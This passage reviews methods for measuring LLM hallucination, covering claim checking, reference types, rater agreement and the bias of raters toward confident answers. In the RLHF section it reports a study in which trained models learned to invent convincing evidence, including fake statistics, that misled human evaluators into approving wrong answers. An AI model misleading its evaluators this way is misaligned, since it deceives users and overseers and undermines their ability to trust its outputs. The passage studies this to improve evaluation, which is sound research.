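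The last step is to combine the verdicts, and evaluators do this in different ways. Suppose a model gives one answer with 10 claims, half of them supported, and another with 50 claims, all supported. FActScore averages the two answers' scores, 50% and 100%, and gives 75%. Pooling the claims gives 55 out of 60, or 92%. A third option is to call a text supported only if all its claims are. In *DecMetrics* (2025), this rule slightly lowered the performance of fact-checking systems, possibly because one minor claim that is hard to verify can cause the whole text to be judged unsupported.

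### SAFE and the reward for saying enough

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extends claim checking to subjects with no single reference. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references in them and removes claims it considers irrelevant to the question. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the model then writes a Google query for each claim, reads the results and uses them to write another query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

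SAFE also addresses a weakness of FActScore. FActScore measures only precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, so a model can score well by writing very little. One sentence giving a person's nationality and profession may well score 100%, while a detailed biography with a few mistakes scores less. For this reason, Min and colleagues advised researchers to report abstention rates and the average number of claims alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography, compared with 37 for ChatGPT.

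SAFE's score, F1@K, rewards a model for making enough supported claims. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer, C the number of all its claims and K the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have, then:

precision P = S / C

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80. If K is 64, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and its F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / (0.80 + 0.625), or about 0.70. The table compares this answer with two other hypothetical answers.

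| Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Precision ranks the shortest answer first, while F1 ranks it last and gives the highest score to the answer with 36 unsupported claims. So F1 isn't a hallucination rate, though it is useful for judging how informative and accurate an answer is overall. To measure hallucination, it is better to look at precision and the number of claims separately.

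The ranking of real models can also depend on the metric. Bang and colleagues note that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's original tests, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The score also depends on the choice of K. With K at 178, the other value in those tests, the answer with 40 supported claims would score 0.35 instead of 0.70. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the models in the comparison make in a given subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge, sets K to the median number of supported claims. Under either rule, adding a few models that make many claims can lower the other models' scores even though their answers haven't changed.

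### What four kinds of reference can settle

A claim check can only be as informative as its reference. The main kinds differ in what they can settle.

| Reference | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Whether the model kept to the facts its author fixed | Details the author did not include |
| Source document | Whether the answer is faithful to the document | Whether the document is right |
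| Curated knowledge base | Well-documented facts about the world | Facts too recent or obscure to be in it |
| Open web | Many recent and obscure facts as well | Claims on which pages conflict or that no accessible page covers |

Scripts and source documents are the easiest references to use because they are short and do not change between checks, but they cover a narrow range of claims. A patient's discharge note can show whether the patient has a history of heart failure, but probably not whether a particular drug is the standard treatment for diabetes.

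An evaluator can address this by combining references. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) used an LLM judge to check the reasoning that models gave for their answers to medical exam questions. The judge first compared each claim with the case, the answer options and a human expert's explanation. If these did not settle the claim, the judge searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. Claims that either reference refuted counted as contradictions, and claims that neither could support or refute counted as fabrications.

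When a panel of three copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and a moderator replaced the model working alone, contradictions fell from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims, but fabrications rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. A single rate would have hidden this difference. "Fabrication" may be too strong a word, because a true claim missing from both references would also count.

The same problem affects curated knowledge bases in general. Annotators for FActScore rejected a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. That inference is reasonable for a film credit. It is weaker for another claim they rejected, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because an encyclopedia might easily omit his donations.

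The open web covers more than a fixed reference, but its contents change, so two evaluators may find different evidence for the same claim. Bang and colleagues prefer the web for testing answers against the latest information, but they need a fixed reference for their own definition of hallucination, which concerns consistency with training data.

For well-documented subjects, the choice of reference may matter less than expected. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches. The number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original results, but the number of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. The lower correlation is more relevant here because a hallucination rate depends on the unsupported claims.

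### Checking the sources that a model cites

By 2025, the easier tests of long answers had few hallucinations left to measure. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models could have a hallucination rate as low as about 1% on LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, even without web search. They designed HalluHard to be harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. After the first answer, another language model asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims throughout.

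For all subjects except programming, an LLM judge takes up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer and checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers should not change.

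SAFE can miss an error like this because it reads only the snippets that Google returns. HalluHard's judge opens web pages and PDFs, and it can search for up to five rounds, stopping sooner if it finds enough evidence. Its verdicts on whether a source supports a claim matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The sample was only about 120 claims from ten answers, so the gap between the two judges is roughly seven claims.

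The two tests show what web search improves. These are the failure rates for research questions.

| Model | Cited source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With web search, both models nearly always cited a real source, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims and almost a third of Claude's went beyond what the source supported. A developer could respond by making the model read its sources more closely, but would learn little about what to fix from a single rating. The rates describe early 2026, and both companies have since released newer models.

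The high hallucination rates in HalluHard also do not measure how many claims were false, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. Without web search, a model has to cite research papers from memory. The rates therefore reflect a demanding definition as well as unreliable models.

For programming questions, the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages or functions that do not exist. If the answer were split into separate claims, the judge could mistake a function the model defined a few lines earlier for an invented one. Checking against a reference therefore does not always mean checking claims one by one.

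### A rubric for each question

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) also gives one verdict per answer, but it has separate criteria for every question. It tests models that take audio as input, with 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds. Many questions contain a false premise. For example, one might ask which violin technique the player uses in a recording of a solo piano.

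A fixed correct answer would not work well for such a question. A model might point out that the instrument is a piano, or it might say that it cannot identify a violin technique. Neither answer invents anything. Each question therefore has a rubric that describes which answers count as hallucinated and which count as grounded, meaning supported by the evidence. A language model drafted the rubrics. The researchers then compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and revised the rubrics where they were too strict or too lenient.

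The judge receives the question, the answer, the rubric and a written description of the clip. It has to examine every claim before giving a verdict, and it can search the web for questions about the outside world. Its final version agreed with human annotators on 90.1% of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Of the components the researchers added, the rubric improved agreement the most, while web search made little difference. These figures may be somewhat inflated because the researchers refined the rubrics and the judge's instructions on the same human-labelled answers they used to measure agreement.

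Soi and colleagues also applied their judge to answers from two earlier audio benchmarks, which scored them only as correct or incorrect. The original scoring gave much higher hallucination rates than human annotators did, partly because it penalized models for admitting uncertainty. The new judge's rates were close to the annotators'. So a reference helps only if the evaluator has also decided which answers are acceptable.

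On MISHAP-Bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated in 36.5% of its answers. A single unsupported detail fails an answer, so this figure is not comparable with a rate per claim. If every answer contained ten claims and errors occurred independently, an error rate of 4.4% per claim would produce about the same result.

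## Do raters agree with each other and with themselves?

Claim checking should be more reliable than rating because it replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. But few studies have compared the reliability of the two methods on the same texts, and much of the direct evidence comes from studies of summaries.

### Rating summaries or ranking them

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) was an early direct test of rater agreement. Four models each summarized 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset whose summaries usually have three sentences, and 100 from XSum, a news dataset whose summaries have one. Crowdworkers judged how well the summaries agreed with the articles. Three workers judged each block of five articles and their 20 summaries.

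In one version of the task, workers rated each summary from 1 to 5. In another, they used best-worst scaling, in which they looked at the four summaries of an article together and picked the most and the least consistent. These two choices establish the whole order except for which of the middle two is better. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) describes a simple way to turn such choices into scores. An item's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

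Tang and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well workers agreed about individual summaries, and split-half reliability to measure how stable the models' scores were. To calculate split-half reliability, they divided the annotations into two groups, scored the models separately in each and correlated the two sets of scores.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
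|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating on a ten-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with the size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

For the last method, workers also scored the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale.

On CNN/DailyMail, agreement on the five-point ratings was barely better than chance. Workers gave many of the summaries a 4 or a 5, so the scores did little to distinguish them. Agreement was better with best-worst scaling, probably because raters had to pick a best and a worst summary, whereas with ratings they could give all four a 5. On XSum the models differed more in quality, and ratings ranked them about as reliably as best-worst scaling did. Today's models make fewer errors in short news summaries than these models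 from 2019 and 2020, so a new study's results would probably be closer to those on CNN/DailyMail.

Best-worst scaling is seriously limited as a measure of hallucination, though, because it ranks models without measuring how often they hallucinate. A worker has to name a best summary even when all four contain invented details, so the method can help someone choose between models but can't show whether the top-ranked one is good enough to use.

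### The same rater a week later

Tang and colleagues also asked 43 workers to repeat their ratings a week later, without advance warning. Across 860 repeated annotations, the ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale. Random ratings would differ by an average of 1.6 points, so the workers were more consistent than chance, but not by a wide margin. Their average change was almost six times the 0.16-point gap between the best and worst models on CNN/DailyMail (4.02 and 3.86).

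Some of this inconsistency comes with any rating scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had people rate how positive or negative words and short phrases are, from −4 to 4, and showed them 180 terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, and more often after longer gaps. When the ratings differed, the average difference was 1.27 points. Averaged over all the repeats, the change was about 0.47 points, or 6% of the scale's length, compared with 23% in Tang and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different intervals and workers, but it makes sense that factual consistency is harder to rate, because a worker has to find an error before judging how bad it is, and may find it on one day and miss it on another.

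Ratings also lost more reliability than best-worst scaling did when the items were complicated. Over all 3,207 terms in the sentiment study, split-half reliability was 0.95 for ratings and 0.98 for best-worst scaling. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it fell to 0.17 for ratings and 0.79 for best-worst scaling.

### Why models rank reliably when summaries do not

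On XSum, workers agreed poorly about individual summaries (an alpha of 0.22) and yet the models' scores were very stable (0.93). The explanation is averaging. Suppose that each rating equals the model's true average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of a mean of n independent ratings is then:

standard error = 1 / √n

Each model received 300 ratings per dataset (100 summaries, each rated by three workers), which gives a standard error of about 0.06 points for one model and 0.08 for the difference between two. On XSum, the lowest-scoring model, BERTSUM, was 0.50 points below the next one, about six times the standard error of the difference. On CNN/DailyMail, three of the four models were within 0.03 points of each other, too close to separate. So ratings can identify a clearly worse model even when they are too noisy to show which summaries contain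 hallucinations.

The study also had every worker judge all four models' summaries of the same article. A strict worker therefore lowered all four scores, which reduces agreement between workers but doesn't change the models' ranking.

The 0.93 correlation still needs some caution because it covers only four models. BERTSUM was so far behind the others that the correlation may largely reflect both halves of the data putting it last. The middle of the ranking was less settled, with PEGASUS scoring above ProphetNet on the five-point scale and below it on the ten-point scale. Averaging also does not remove a bias that the raters share.

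Tang and colleagues consider the ranking of models more important than agreement on single summaries, since people usually evaluate models to find the best one. That is fair for a leaderboard, but an editor deciding whether to publish a particular summary needs a reliable judgment of that summary, which the five-point ratings did not provide.

### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods more directly, using 120 long summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three people rated each summary as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and 1 to 5 for the papers. In the finer-grained method, three people marked each clause as faithful to the source or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. The table gives the average standard deviation between annotators, with all scores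 converted to a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, models prevented from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The drop from 18.5 to 6.8 is the best-known result but the least secure. Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary ratings for the stories from an earlier study, so different annotators used the two methods. For the biomedical papers, they collected both sets of judgements themselves, and the improvement was smaller, at 4.5 and 2.4 points. The difference still favours judging clauses in every case.

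Part of the gain comes from how the scores are calculated. If a summary has 20 clauses, changing one verdict moves its score by 5 points out of 100, whereas one step on a five-point scale is worth 20 or 25 points, depending on the conversion. Disagreements about clauses can also cancel out. Two annotators who each reject two of the 20 clauses will both give the summary a 90, even if they rejected different ones. The lower standard deviation shows that the annotators' totals were closer, but not that they found the same errors.

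Closer totals still let researchers draw firmer conclusions from the same number of summaries. When Krishna and colleagues compared automatic metrics with the human scores for the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause judgements and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, much as ratings and best-worst scaling both ranked the XSum models reliably.

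Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries. Annotators judged whole summaries in 37 of them, and only 12 of the 44 reported how well the annotators agreed.

### Running the same benchmark twice

An LLM judge's scores can also change from one run to the next. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tested this on hallucination benchmarks for models that describe images or answer questions about them. They ran each benchmark twice on 20 versions of nine models and correlated the two sets of results. They then repeated this with reworded questions.

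| Benchmark | Method | Repeated run | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, questions | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Share of mentioned objects not in the image | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| OpenCHAIR | The same, with a wider vocabulary | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| MMHal | Hallucination score from an LLM judge | 0.88 | 0.88 |
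| GAVIE | Hallucination score from an LLM judge | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| HQH | Judge checks the main answer and counts further false claims | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two benchmarks in which an LLM judge gives an overall score were the least reliable when only the random seed changed. Even a correlation of 0.91 allows large changes in a ranking. In each of GAVIE's two runs, the second-place model was missing from the other run's top five.

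The yes-or-no benchmarks gave almost identical results when repeated, but not when the researchers reversed the questions so that the correct answer switched between "yes" and "no". Some models tended to favor one answer whatever the question. Qwen-VL-7B, for instance, answered "yes" to 33% of the original POPE questions and 2% of the reversed ones, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Results for image descriptions also depended on the wording of the instruction. When it changed from "Describe the image" to "Provide a description of the image", the average description from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and its share of invented objects fell from 15% to 4%. A reference makes the verdict on each answer repeatable, but the benchmark's result still depends on how the question is worded.

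HQH is Yan and colleagues' own benchmark. Like MMHal and GAVIE, it uses open questions and an LLM judge, but its judge compares the main answer with a gold answer and then counts any other claims that contradict the image. HQH's results were more stable than MMHal's or GAVIE's. They also correlated better with human verdicts (0.96, compared with 0.75 for MMHal and 0.79 for GAVIE). This is good evidence for giving a judge specific questions instead of asking it for a score. However, the judging method may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also wrote new questions for HQH and removed the faulty ones by hand.

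### Recent agreement figures

Annotators who could consult verified answers have reached some of the highest agreement on record. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) covers the Arabic benchmark HalluScore, for which two annotators marked the responses of 17 models as hallucinated or not. Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

One of the questions asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model answered 1945, which is the right year, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus. A rater without the verified answer might look up the year and pass the reply, or might think the wrong university was the user's mistake. Two raters who have the verified answer and a written rule for such cases are much more likely to agree.

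*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a second Arabic dataset, reports similar figures, with a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated and 0.80 for the detailed type of hallucination. But these figures measure agreement between an expert and assistants who were reviewing the expert's annotations, and seeing an existing label may make people more likely to agree with it.

Having a reference does not guarantee high agreement. Valjakka and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.81 for answers to general factual questions, but only 0.69 for answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), people judged whether answers were faithful to retrieved documents, and their agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for three or more raters. The researchers had selected answers that shared few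 words with the correct one, which probably made them harder to judge.

Agreement between people and machines can be much lower. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that explains a university's rules for postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions for groundedness (whether the policy documents support the answer) and correctness, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Four questions have no groundedness score because the system blocked them. Farinas and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a less compressed version of the chatbot's small language model.

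| Comparison | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The three people with one another, original chatbot (alpha) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 with the people, original chatbot (weighted kappa) | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 with the people, less compressed model (weighted kappa) | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The judge gave higher correctness scores than the people did, averaging 1.44 compared with 1.24. It matched their scores on 18 of the 43 original answers and on 30 of the new ones. Farinas and colleagues think that a judge agrees better with people when the answers are better. That may be true, but the two versions also ran on different software, and with so few questions, a dozen verdicts are enough to move kappa from 0.14 to 0.46.

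The difference between 0.94 and 0.14 does not show that verified answers solve the problem of unreliable ratings. The 0.94 is for agreement between two people who gave yes-or-no verdicts on short factual answers in Arabic, while the 0.14 is for agreement between a machine and people, both using a three-point scale to rate answers about university rules. The scale can't be the main cause of the low figure, because the three people used the same one and agreed well with each other.

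Agreement depends heavily on the material, even when the method stays the same. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) had people mark hallucinations in 20,000 answers to questions about images, using the same guidelines throughout. The annotators agreed most on answers that people had written with deliberate mistakes and least on a random sample of model answers. Agreement also varied by model and by language, with the lowest in French and the highest in Chinese. A fair test of the two methods would therefore have the same people apply both to the same answers.

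### When the answer is ambiguous

Defenders of ratings can reply that some disagreement arises because the cases themselves are unclear, which is not a flaw in the method. For example, two careful raters could easily disagree about the simulated patient's invented sister.

FaithBench, by Bao and colleagues, includes labels for borderline cases. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", annotators could label part of a summary "benign" (unsupported by the source, but acceptable to a reader because common knowledge or logic supports it) or "questionable" (people may differ on whether it is a hallucination). Most of the 11 annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for "consistent" and "unwanted" alone. It fell to 0.68 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category.

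The results vary greatly depending on which grey cases count as hallucinations. These are the percentages of summaries with a hallucination for three of the ten models.

| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Still, GPT-4o is the best of the ten under the two stricter definitions of a hallucination, while GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks above it when benign cases also count as hallucinations. An evaluator who labels every case yes or no has to choose between these definitions, and often doesn't tell the reader which one was used.

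Raters probably also disagree because some of them overlook hallucinations. FaithBench's annotators first worked alone, and alpha in that round was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements, even though the researchers encouraged them to stand by verdicts they were confident about. Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that even experienced people miss hallucinations. Oversight is the likely cause of the disagreements that discussion settled, and ambiguity is a better explanation for those that remained.

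Annotators disagree more when they have to say exactly which words are hallucinated. In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on source documents, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of the marked passages, according to *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025). In an example from Mickus and colleagues, a model was asked what a black sheep was doing and replied in two sentences that it was grazing. All three annotators thought the model had invented this, but one marked the whole reply, another marked two long stretches, and the third marked four short phrases.

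*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) found that, in the same dataset, 80% to 86% of the characters labelled as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators. Some annotators marked accurate descriptions attached to a wrongly identified object. Others marked correct guesses about where a photograph was taken, because nothing in the picture confirmed them. These percentages exaggerate the disagreement about whether an answer is hallucinated, because an annotator who marks a whole paragraph adds hundreds of characters that nobody else marked.

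Claim checking avoids part of this problem by fixing the units in advance, so annotators don't have to decide where an error begins and ends, though they may still disagree about its type. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of AI agents in industrial work, an LLM judge and human reviewers agreed in 32 cases that there was a hallucination but not on its type or location. The researchers note that two qualified reviewers can legitimately differ on whether a claim is a fabrication or a faulty inference.

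Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect hallucinated passages in 14 languages, used a dataset called Mu-SHROOM that records the share of annotators who marked each part of an answer as hallucinated. A detector can then earn credit for expressing uncertainty where annotators were divided. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) instead recommends rechecking the labels. When LLM judges disagreed with the original labels and gave detailed reasons, human adjudicators usually sided with the judges. The original annotators may have missed errors, or a well-argued explanation may persuade adjudicators whether or not it is correct.

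## Do ratings track truth or a confident style?

People may believe a statement more readily when it sounds confident. Averaging ratings can't remove this bias, which would be especially damaging to a measure of hallucination because a model could lower its measured hallucination rate by changing its tone without changing its facts.

### What crowdworkers missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with 1,500 outputs from five models. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One version of the instructions asked for a cautious, uncertain response, another for an authoritative, persuasive one, and two more for simple or complex language. A fifth left the style open. Crowdworkers, who did not see the instructions, marked whether each output contained a factual error, misrepresented the request or had any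 of five other faults.

An instruction to sound confident might also change how many errors a model makes, so Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 of the outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which were more common under the cautious instruction (24%) than with the normal tone (3.5%).

| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowdworkers | Request misrepresented, researchers |
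|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

For both factual errors and misrepresented requests, the crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers. In cautious outputs, they reported factual errors 57% as often as the researchers did, but in assertive outputs only 9% as often. Missing a misrepresented request is harder to excuse than missing a factual error, which may take a web search to find, because the request was on the screen and, for a summary, included the whole article.

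The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few workers can have looked up much. The job paid £0.60 for a pair of outputs, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

Agreement between the workers did not reveal this. In an earlier round with a similar set-up, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

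That earlier round also suggests how the bias arises. Some outputs, included as an attention check, answered a different request from the one shown. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression of a response, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. When a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

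The study's main weakness is that the researchers served as the experts. They had a hypothesis about tone, and nobody can hide the tone of a text from the person reading it. Their sample was also small. If they divided the 300 outputs evenly among the five versions, their percentages correspond to factual errors in about 12 of 59 normal outputs and 14 of 57 assertive ones, which is little evidence that assertive outputs contained more errors. The finding that crowdworkers missed most of the errors is much more secure, because the gap between experts and crowdworkers was 16 percentage points for normal outputs and 22 for assertive ones.

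### Preferring the better-written answer

Other early studies asked people which answer they preferred. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. They showed 71 crowdworkers pairs of unlabeled answers, one from an imitation model and one from ChatGPT. Across 255 prompts, the workers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

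But on Natural Questions, a factual test covering subjects in Wikipedia, the largest model's score fell from 20 before the training to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mainly changed the model's style. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% for both the imitation model and ChatGPT.

The raters' approval was partly deserved, because the original models often failed to follow instructions and the imitations stayed on task. The study shows that people can approve of a model even as its factual knowledge gets worse. It does not show how many false statements the raters overlooked, because the factual test used different questions from the 255 prompts.

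Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled which errors the answers contained. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited by hand those that did not follow the instructions. One version contained major factual errors, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 "experts" (people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4 and Claude-1. They chose the better of two answers or declared a tie.

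Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two versions have ratings A and B, the expected score of the first against the second, counting a tie as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
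| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, about 100 words, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

By this formula, the correct 100-word answer would score only 59% against the one with major errors with crowdworkers as judges, compared with 83% with experts and 97% with GPT-4. Crowdworkers even rated the answer with major errors above a correct answer half as long. GPT-4 was much better at telling true from false when both answers were well written, but it too rated the answer with major factual errors above the correct but ungrammatical one. Only the experts rated the ungrammatical answer above both answers with several factual errors.

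Wu and Aji had asked for the better answer rather than the more truthful one, and their prompt for the LLM judges mentioned the level of detail, which partly invited a preference for longer answers. They therefore repeated the comparison with separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. GPT-4's verdicts on accuracy improved markedly, but the crowdworkers' did not. This suggests that the wording of the question doesn't fully explain the crowdworkers' errors, and that they probably weren't checking the facts.

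### Models trained on human approval

Developers also use ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If raters favour convincing answers, this training may make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

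Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

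| Task and source of the training signal | Change in the share of outputs that people approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests of the code | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

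The models' real accuracy barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators' error rate was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so laziness doesn't explain these results. After training, the arguments were harder to fault. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

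The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and both tasks were hard to judge in the time allowed. The result still matters for measuring hallucination because commercial chatbots also learn from human preferences. Once developers have trained a model to please raters, a good score from similar raters is weaker evidence that its answers are true.

A confident tone is useful evidence of accuracy only if models sound surer when they are more likely to be right. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) compared how assertive a model sounded when explaining whether political statements were true with its internal certainty, an estimate of the probability it assigned to its verdict being right. The two were only weakly correlated, and the model often sounded sure when its internal certainty was low. A rater who relies on tone therefore learns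 little about the model's confidence, and even less about whether its claims are true.

### LLM judges without a reference

An LLM judge doesn't get tired or skip text, and in Wu and Aji's study GPT-4 penalized factual errors more than the crowdworkers did. But without a reference, it can only compare an answer with what it learned in training.

*No Free Labels* (2025) tested LLM judges against human labels for 1,200 model responses. According to an *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the research, the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with the human labels. A judge without a reference is therefore least useful on the hard questions where a model is most likely to hallucinate.

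Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked whether a better judge could make up for missing evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model replies that the passages it retrieved do not give the cost, although one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, and the modest tone hid the error as well as a confident one could have. Once it also saw the passages, the judge pointed out the price range.

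The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Material | No evidence | Source text | Reference answer or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about documents (range for three judges) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 | – |
| Sentences from news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 | 0.552 |
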